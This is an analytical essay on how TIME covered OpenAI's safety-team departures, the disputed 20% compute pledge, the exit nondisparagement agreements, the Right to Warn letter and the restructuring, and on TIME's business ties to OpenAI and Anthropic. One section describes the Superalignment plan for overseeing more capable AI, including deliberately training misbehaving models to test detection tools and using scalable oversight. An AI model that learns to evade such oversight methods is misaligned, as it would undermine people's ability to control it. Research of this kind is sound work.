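# TIME's coverage of OpenAI's safety departures and its move away from nonprofit control

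## The events, TIME's articles and TIME's ties to the companies

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 its leaders believed they needed outside investment to build such systems, so they created a business arm controlled by the nonprofit. This was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that it limited investors' returns.

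Between November 2023 and October 2025, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and rehired him, the two leaders of a prominent safety team resigned, former employees objected to contracts that kept them silent, and the company restructured the nonprofit's control of the business. TIME covered all of these events. During the same period, TIME signed a licensing deal with OpenAI. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs a company that has invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anyone who uses TIME as a source on OpenAI therefore needs to ask how much of the reporting is TIME's own and whether these business ties influenced it.

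### From the firing to the restructuring

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, the chief executive, after concluding that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, was one of the board members who removed him. Within days the company's president had quit in protest, Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI project, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever said he regretted his part. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back.

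TIME's October 2025 timeline of the dispute describes the board as "replaced" at this point, which is nearly right, though Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman's message to staff, which OpenAI published, named him to the new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Sutskever lost his board seat, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the board was not obliged to fire him. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though in haste and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. It concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about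 product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of Altman's return, oversaw the review, and the public knows its findings through their committee's summary.

In June 2024 TIME quoted the phrase about removal but left out the rest. The omission favoured neither side, because the finding on the board's discretion would have helped Altman's critics and the finding that safety was not the cause would have helped the company.

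Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He and Jan Leike had led the Superalignment team, which researched ways to keep AI systems smarter than humans under human control. Leike posted the words "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why in a longer thread later that week, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. In the same week, the public learned that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter on 4 June, asking for freedom to raise safety concerns.

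In September 2024, Altman told a conference in Turin that OpenAI had been thinking about restructuring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI looks to shift away from nonprofit roots*. In December, the board set out a plan that would have ended nonprofit control, arguing that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a changed version on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit kept control of the new company and that Microsoft received a 27% stake.

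Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified. The meaning of "AGI" therefore has commercial consequences, and TIME's definition varied. Its June 2024 interview used the term for a technology that could perform economically valuable tasks better than a human, which could include a program that beats people at only a few paid tasks. In September 2024 TIME used "generally smarter than humans" and credited the phrase to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company. A day later it corrected the attribution, because the phrase was OpenAI's. The definition with "most economically valuable work" appeared in April 2025. It sets a higher bar than the June wording and is easier to check than whether a system is generally smarter than humans.

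### What TIME published

TIME's first article on the departures, the 14 May 2024 story about Sutskever, is almost certainly Bloomberg's work. Its first three paragraphs match those of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever Is Leaving the Company* (2024) word for word, including a missing "the" where Sutskever "called trajectory of OpenAI" miraculous. The same error appears in *Sutskever leaving post at Openai* (Metz, 2024), the version printed by the National Post, a Canadian newspaper, which credits Rachel Metz of Bloomberg, with additional reporting from Shirin Ghaffary.

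TIME's text diverges starting in the fourth paragraph, probably because Bloomberg kept revising the story. Fortune had posted a shorter version, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024), by 7:46 p.m. on 14 May, and it shares several later sentences with TIME's. So a writer who cites TIME for the details of Sutskever's exit is most likely citing a news agency. The story covers his part in Altman's firing at length but never mentions the Superalignment team.

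TIME first covered the departures the following week, in passing, in an article about the actress Scarlett Johansson. She had accused OpenAI of giving its chatbot a voice like hers after she declined to provide one. The article was out by 23 May, when the trade association LeadingAge Ohio reposted its opening as *The Scarlett Johansson Dispute Erodes Public Trust In OpenAI* (2024). In it, TIME repeated its sources' 2023 claim that Altman had a history of being misleading and deceptive. It added that Sutskever had compiled a list of 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled OpenAI executives. These claims are consistent with WilmerHale's finding about trust, and the article is one of the few places where TIME drew on sources inside the dispute over Altman rather than on public statements.

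TIME's two reports on the Right to Warn letter differ considerably in how much original reporting they contain. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* takes OpenAI's response and a comment from the signatories' lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, from the New York Times. Its only interviewee is Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which also supplied the article's polling figures. A day later, Billy Perrigo and Will Henshall published interviews with two former OpenAI employees, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team. They credited Vox with the story of the exit agreements and quoted Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who thought the letter would damage trust inside the company. Their article contains more first-hand testimony than any other TIME article on these events.

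In September 2024 TIME put Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo on its annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. *Ilya Sutskever* (2024) relies on public statements because Sutskever declined an interview through a spokesperson. Harry Booth spoke to Leike for *Jan Leike* (2024), but the quotes from that conversation are about research, and the accusations against OpenAI come from Leike's posts in May. *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), written by Tharin Pillay according to the reference list of *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, includes new remarks on the dangers of AGI.

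TIME's main articles on the restructuring date from 2025. In *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, Booth reported on Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and obtained comments from two signatories and from OpenAI. TIME published the timeline in October, with remarks from lawyers, campaigners and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. TIME evidently updated it in a hurry, since the opening quotes an emailed statement from Bonta but TIME left in a note further down that it could not reach his office before publication. The timeline also has no entry for the resignations of May 2024, going from the 2023 firing to Musk's lawsuits and the restructuring.

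The articles that bear most directly on these events are below. TIME published more about OpenAI than this.

| Date | Subject | Author | Kind | TIME's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever's departure | Rachel Metz, Bloomberg | Wire story | None apparent |
| By 23 May 2024 | Johansson dispute | TIME | News analysis | Its sources of 2023 on Altman's honesty |
| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | TIME, with Will Henshall | News report | Interview with Daniel Colson |
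| 5 June 2024 | Two former OpenAI employees | Billy Perrigo, Will Henshall | Interview | Testimony of Saunders and Kokotajlo |
| 5 September 2024 | Sutskever | Billy Perrigo | Profile | Spokesperson's reply only |
| 5 September 2024 | Leike | Harry Booth | Profile | Interview, mainly on research |
| 5 September 2024 | Kokotajlo | Tharin Pillay | Profile | Remarks on the risks of AGI |
| April 2025 | Letter to the attorneys general | Harry Booth | News report | Comments from Stuart Russell, Sunny Gandhi and OpenAI |
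| 28 October 2025 | The whole restructuring dispute | TIME | Timeline | Comments from Rob Bonta, Jill Horwitz, Tyler Johnston, Judith Bell and others |

### TIME's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain or lose by the judgement, whether or not the judgement suffers. Bias is an actual distortion, and a critic who alleges it has to point to facts left out of the work, sources chosen to suit one side, or a change of tone once money is at stake. TIME plainly has conflicts of interest when it writes about OpenAI, but this doesn't establish whether its coverage has been biased.

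The larger tie is a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, which TIME (2024) announced on 27 June 2024. OpenAI gained access to TIME's current articles and 101 years of its archives, to improve its products and to display in answers to users, with a citation and a link back. TIME gained access to OpenAI's technology for building new products, and a chance to advise on how ChatGPT presents journalism. OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024) describes the terms in nearly the same words. Neither announcement mentions training AI models, but Axios' *Time strikes licensing deal with OpenAI*, citing a statement from TIME, reported that OpenAI could also use the archives for training. The companies did not disclose any payment, though Axios noted that OpenAI's earlier deals with publishers had included compensation.

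TIME is tied to Anthropic through its owner, Benioff, who is chief executive of the software company Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. Leike went to work at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. If the two interests affected TIME's coverage, they would have opposite effects, because the licensing deal gives TIME a reason to criticize OpenAI less and the investment gives Benioff a reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI.

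The dates of TIME's articles offer a rough test of whether its deal with OpenAI influenced its coverage. TIME published both reports on the Right to Warn letter about three weeks before it announced the deal, though the two companies were probably already negotiating in early June. Even so, the reports were critical. Perrigo and Henshall quoted Saunders calling Altman "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". The coverage did not soften after TIME signed. The September profiles repeated Leike's charge that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, Booth's article of April 2025 gave most of its space to people who wanted regulators to intervene, and the October timeline ended its account of the settlement with a watchdog's doubts. The test can detect only the cruder kinds of influence, because published articles would not reveal an editor's decision not to pursue a story.

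Booth's profile of Leike contains no criticism of Anthropic, his new employer, though short pieces for honours lists seldom include any. In a profile of Sutskever published the same day, however, Perrigo counted Anthropic among the companies whose founders had promised safer AI, and wrote that "with each new entrant, the race has only accelerated".

In September 2024, TIME disclosed its OpenAI deal in a note at the end of all three profiles. Leike's profile has a further sentence on Benioff, Salesforce and Anthropic. TIME modified that page in April 2026, but the sentence already appears in a September 2024 copy on TIME's partner site and in TIME's own copy from January 2025. The disclosures were uneven. The profile of Sutskever discusses Anthropic, but the closing note in the partner site's copy covers only OpenAI.

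The 2025 articles look worse on disclosure. Copies of Booth's April report and the October timeline disclose neither tie. Copies can lose an article's closing lines, so they are weaker evidence than the live pages, but the partner site that holds Booth's report kept the disclosure notes on the 2024 profiles. The Associated Press (2025), which has its own licensing agreement with OpenAI, covered the same open letter and disclosed the agreement at the end. If TIME ran its two articles without such a note, it fell short of what the AP did with the same story and of its own practice seven months earlier.

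Vox Media is a useful comparison because its critical story and its deal with OpenAI came closer together. Its site Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024, and Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quoted from it the same day. Twelve days later, OpenAI published *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024). Vox Media opened its archives to OpenAI in return for attribution and reader traffic from ChatGPT, along with OpenAI's technology for its shopping and advertising tools. Companies rarely draft such an agreement in twelve days, so Vox very likely published one of the year's most damaging stories about OpenAI while its parent was in talks with the company. This counts against the assumption that such deals stop newsrooms from publishing critical stories, though one case cannot show that they never influence a newsroom.

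Publishers without a deal had interests of their own. TIME took OpenAI's response to the Right to Warn letter from The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time.

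## Why the safety researchers left and what their team had been promised

Within a few days in May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned in protest, and OpenAI closed the team they had led. William Saunders, a former member of the team, told a Senate subcommittee that September that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). This fits what Leike has said about his own resignation, but Sutskever has since given a different reason for his departure under oath.

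### Sutskever's reasons

Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI under its current leadership, and that he was moving to a project "very personally meaningful" to him. Altman called him "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation", according to TIME's story that day.

In June TIME wrote that his reasons were unknown, but by September it had hinted at one. Perrigo's profile noted that other safety staff had left at the same time with gloomier statements, which "seemed to underline the impression" of a deep change inside OpenAI.

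The timing of Sutskever's announcement in May is poor evidence of why he left, because he had stopped working at OpenAI six months earlier. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to people who knew the team's work, Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return in November 2023. Some outlets had reported that he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it.

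In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that they described building safe superintelligence as "our sole focus". Sutskever wanted the new company to avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race". Perrigo read this as a dig at OpenAI and the most critical thing Sutskever had said about it in public, which was probably right at the time.

Sutskever's sworn testimony is much harsher, though mostly about Altman's honesty. Musk's lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025 as part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. When the lawyer asked why he left, Sutskever replied that he had "a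 big new vision" which "felt more suitable for a new company". The lawyer next asked about the value of his shares, without asking whether distrust of Altman or worries about safety had also contributed to his departure.

Sutskever came closer to connecting Altman's conduct with safety when he testified at the trial in May 2026. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he called this conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes more of his answer, in which he objects to an "environment where executives don't have the correct information". That is a complaint about management, and it would apply to any ambitious project. He was also explaining why he had supported the firing, not why he resigned. He did describe the Superalignment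 team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

Sutskever has financial reasons to go easy on the company. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to WIRED, and in the deposition he guessed that OpenAI was paying his legal fees. He may have softened his account of his exit as a result, although he still stood by a memo that called Altman a liar. Most likely, he had lost trust in Altman by 2023 and left in 2024 mainly to pursue his own research. He has never said that he resigned over safety, so the profile would have been better supported if it had relied only on the colleagues who said they did.

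Sutskever has said little about the research. In the deposition he called it "new and different", and investors have been willing to fund it on that basis. By the time the transcript became public, Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

### Leike's reasons

Leike gave a much fuller explanation, which Sharon Goldman and Kahn quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, until they "reached a breaking point". He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He ended by asking the remaining employees to change the culture themselves and told them "I am counting on you", so he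 evidently thought the company could still improve.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set out an unusual plan for the team he was defending. Developers correct today's models partly by having people judge their output, and OpenAI argued that this would stop working once models did things that people could not reliably judge. The team therefore meant to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human ability that would take over much of the research on controlling more capable systems. To build it, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and tools for detecting bad behaviour in the trained models. It also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its tools caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and admitted that it might fail.

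One part of the plan was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Someone who cannot check a long program line by line may still be able to check a list of suspected faults from a second model. When Booth interviewed Leike for TIME in September 2024, Leike singled out this area for "a lot of good progress in the last year". He expected smaller, trusted models to do more and more of the work of aligning larger ones.

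This is close to the plan of July 2023, and Leike was now pursuing it at Anthropic, which is also building advanced AI. He objected to OpenAI's priorities but had not given up on the research, or on the idea that companies could do it while building the systems that need it. Booth wrote that for Leike "it's not about which company wins". The profile does not cover how much compute Anthropic gives its alignment researchers, a natural question for someone who had just complained about compute at his last job.

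### The promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI made the promise twice in the July 2023 announcement. At the top, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share "over the next four years" to work on superintelligence alignment in general. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" for this work and said it expected many teams to contribute.

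The percentage therefore applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which it would spend over four years. Both TIME profiles left this out. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI had promised the team "20% of OpenAI's computing power", and Booth wrote of "20% of its total computing resources", though he quoted the purpose correctly. A reader in September 2024 would have taken either phrase to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI was then running. In fairness to TIME, the shorthand started with the team's own leader, Leike, who wrote in July 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

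The difference can be large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. Twenty percent of that is 20 units, or 5 units a year for four years. If the company's supply then grew to 300 units a year, those 5 units would be less than 2% of it. Twenty percent of the new supply would be 60 units, twelve times as much.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The source listed several possible methods, which the table applies to the same example alongside TIME's version.

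| Reading of the promise | Units per year | Share of a yearly supply of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the July 2023 compute each year | 5 | 1.7% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2, then 14 to 17 | Under 1%, then about 5% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute each year | 20 | 6.7% |
| 20% of current compute, as TIME implied | 60 | 20% |

Whether the team would get 5 or 20 units a year depends on what "compute" means. If it means a fixed pool of computing time, the team's share is 20 units in total, or 5 a year for four years. If it means chips, the team could use a fifth of them every year for four years, which comes to 20 units a year.

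Kahn's main finding was that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people told him this anonymously because they feared for their jobs or equity. The team got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and when it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

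Five of the sources said access got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, but another said the problems had been there from the start. If that person is right, Sutskever's loss of influence cannot fully explain them, and OpenAI may never have planned how to supply what it had announced.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise than Kahn's headline suggests. The team lasted about ten months of the four years. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, it could have given the team 1% or 2% by May 2024 and still been on schedule. Kahn's sources also gave no figure for what the team did receive, so it may or may not have reached the 5% that an even spread would require. The refusals are stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a company that intended to keep it on any reading had little reason to keep turning down requests from a team so far below its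 share. OpenAI also closed the team, so this team could not receive any compute in the final year.

Altman replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and saying that OpenAI was committed to doing more. In a longer post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". Altman and Brockman did not address the missing compute in the parts of these replies that TIME and Kahn quoted.

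That July, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its pledge of 20% of its compute. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so the company could avoid giving a figure by answering yes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in August, pledging at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

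Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But the pledge had covered only superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, OpenAI said this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the 2024 wording, all of this could count towards the 20%, including tests that OpenAI would have to run before releasing a product anyway. Altman did not say which compute he meant, so he may also have made the pledge more generous. If he meant the current supply, the pledge in the example would be 60 units a year instead of 5. But outsiders could not check the pledge without a stated base or a published count of what qualified as safety work.

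### Where the team's members and work went

About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when Leike left. According to Kahn, OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Kokotajlo said some of them had joined teams where they could continue similar projects.

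Altman and Brockman presented the change as one of method. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That research strategy is defensible, but the contrast is overstated. The Superalignment team also ran experiments, and in December 2023 it published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

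The researchers lost a group with its own mission and a leader who could argue for its budget. Kahn's sources said only Sutskever had enough standing to win arguments over compute. Once the staff were spread across other teams, their work would have had to compete for chips with those teams' other projects.

Many safety researchers left OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024), Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. That group included people outside the Superalignment team. Goldman named eight people who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

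The estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed it in its response to Goldman. The company said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate". Kokotajlo thought that people were "sort of individually giving up", but admitted that he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Not every exit that year was a resignation. When Sutskever and Leike left, Fortune (2024) grouped them with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over a leak. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI lost much of its expertise on long-term risks in 2024, but much weaker evidence that people left in a mass protest.

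Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the 2026 trial that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs within the company, but Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Piedmont Exedra also reported that the Superalignment team closed at the same time, which must be a mistake, because OpenAI had disbanded that team in May 2024.

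## Promises not to criticise OpenAI and the demand for a right to warn

Kahn's anonymous sources had good reason to fear for their equity. From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

A promise not to criticise a company is called a nondisparagement agreement, and it covers even criticism that is true or based on public information. A former researcher who had signed one with OpenAI could not post that the company's published safety plan is too weak, although anyone can read the plan. A confidentiality agreement covers a company's non-public information, flattering or not. It would stop the same researcher from publishing an unreleased model's safety test results, even if they were excellent. Whistleblower protection is a legal ban on punishing people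 for certain kinds of reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that railway workers in the United States, for example, have this protection when they report hazardous safety conditions.

### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper of Vox uncovered the arrangement, starting on 17 May with *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). She had seen an exit agreement that banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for life. It also banned them from admitting that the agreement existed, which helps explain why the public didn't learn of it for five years. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the promise after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

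Piper's second article, published by Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A departing employee received a letter giving them 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if they wanted to keep their vested units (OpenAI's term for its shares). Such a release is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the promises of silence. In return, employees got only the equity they had already earned.

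The release itself could come with a much shorter deadline, which was seven days in two cases Piper reviewed. When one employee asked for another week to study the release, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people signed. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat and told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, which are share sales arranged by the company. Employees can normally sell their shares only in these sales, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A person excluded from all of them would keep their shares, but might own millions of dollars' worth and be unable to sell any.

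Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said of the provision on "potential equity cancellation" in the exit papers: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made these statements hard to accept. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity. Those documents included the 60-day rule and let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. The clauses above Altman's signature covered what he said he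 had not known about, and OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked about the contradiction. The signature does not prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI then said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from existing clauses, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. In a message to former staff, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed.

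Not all the emails released their recipients from the clause. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects several people's accounts of them. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had no equity, received an email "releasing" him from the clause. Saunders received one stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves the promise in place and allows the company to change its mind. Beth Barnes, another former employee, pointed out that only a document signed by both sides could change the terms of her agreement, so the legal effect of an email was unclear.

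Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the contract. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the reversal, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She saw no way the company could have singled them out. Sutskever was an exception, she said, because his clause was mutual. This may be another reason he said so little about OpenAI in public before he had to testify.

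OpenAI also kept its control over share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell "at the same price", and that the company did not expect this to change. But CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

### TIME's interviews and its errors

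For TIME's article of 5 June, Perrigo and Henshall interviewed two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo. Saunders resigned in February 2024 and signed the exit papers to keep the right to sell his equity. Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, left in April and refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him millions of dollars.

The reversal did little to reassure Saunders. OpenAI had already told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he said in the interview that by talking to TIME he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". The wording of his email and OpenAI's control over tender offers both gave him reason to worry. TIME explained neither, so its readers could not judge how realistic his fear was.

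Saunders and Kokotajlo also told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without a nondisparagement clause. Barnes agreed, saying that financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She said confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators did more to keep researchers quiet. If she is right, the restriction OpenAI withdrew in May 2024 did less to silence researchers than the confidentiality agreements it kept.

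TIME's report of 4 June is less reliable. It says former employees could lose their vested equity if they broke the agreement, but leaves out OpenAI's promise, made almost two weeks earlier, not to cancel that equity. A reader could easily have thought the threat still stood, though the next day's article did report the reversal. TIME also wrongly wrote that Sutskever's departure had made the agreements public. Piper made them public, after Kokotajlo had posted online about refusing to sign.

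On 7 June TIME published a fuller account in *A Timeline of All the Recent Accusations Leveled at OpenAI and Sam Altman*, which covers the reversal, the apology and the leaked signatures. It is the best TIME article to cite on the exit papers, but it overstates Altman's denial by implying that he denied knowing about the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. His apology mentioned only the threat to equity.

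TIME's profile of Kokotajlo that September put his stake at about $2 million and did not say whether he had kept it. He almost certainly had, because OpenAI's message to former staff covered people who had refused to sign, and his lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, mentioned the restoration of his equity in an article for CNN, according to Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo still took a risk, because he and his wife decided before anyone knew OpenAI would back down. The profile also misattributed a definition of AGI, which probably came from a post in which Kokotajlo had quoted OpenAI's phrase.

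### The argument of the Right to Warn letter

Seven named and six anonymous signatories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. All four current OpenAI employees among them stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Its argument rests on four premises:

1. AI companies know things that outsiders do not, including what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
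2. Outsiders cannot make them share this information. Companies have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight.
3. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.
4. Whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks are legal.

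The signatories concluded that employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies accountable until governments can do so effectively. TIME's articles of 4 and 7 June both reported this as a claim that employees are the only ones who can. The stronger claim is much easier to refute, since courts and boards also have some power over a company.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, applied the argument to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. He wrote that an employee who sees their company break one can tell only the company. OpenAI's compute pledge is a good example, since only anonymous insiders revealed that requests for compute had been refused.

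Bullock and Arnold illustrate the fourth premise with a hypothetical case. A company's own tests show that its new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. It is uncertain whether this is illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government might have no legal recourse if the company fired them.

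The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
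- They will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met part of the first demand. It answered the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline does not meet the second demand unless it also reaches regulators and an independent body.

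Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, gave an interview the same day that suggests why staff might want to raise concerns outside the company. He said that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. It later fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers, and he said he was told that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI maintained that sharing the document had leaked confidential plans. Mowshowitz found no public denial of Aschenbrenner's account, but it is still only one side of the dispute.

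### Objections to the letter

Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who criticised the letter, agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. He objected to the fourth demand, which he thought would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose dangerous information on their own judgement. He described an informal bargain at the leading AI companies, under which employees could talk freely in public about catastrophic risk as long as they kept company secrets. If safety staff broke that bargain, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

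TIME replied on 5 June that Achiam's argument partly depends on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question. That is a fair point about secrecy, since keeping a danger confidential helps nobody if the people in charge ignore it. But Achiam was mostly worried about trust between colleagues, and a product manager might shut out safety researchers even if Altman is honest.

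Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered Achiam more directly. She said colleagues include her in launch discussions, knowing her concerns could delay the launch, because they trust her to be reasonable. But her example is about objecting inside a company, while Achiam's main worry was leaks of confidential information.

The charge of "carte blanche" is partly right. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists, but said that without one, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". OpenAI had no process that clearly met their standard, so under the demand its employees could have gone public at once. TIME left this provision out of all three of its June articles, which made the fourth demand look milder than it was and Achiam's objection less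 reasonable.

Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories but thought the fourth demand went too far. He preferred that someone who sees an extreme danger break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue that person. His approach would protect trust inside companies, but it would leave warnings to people who can afford to lose their jobs.

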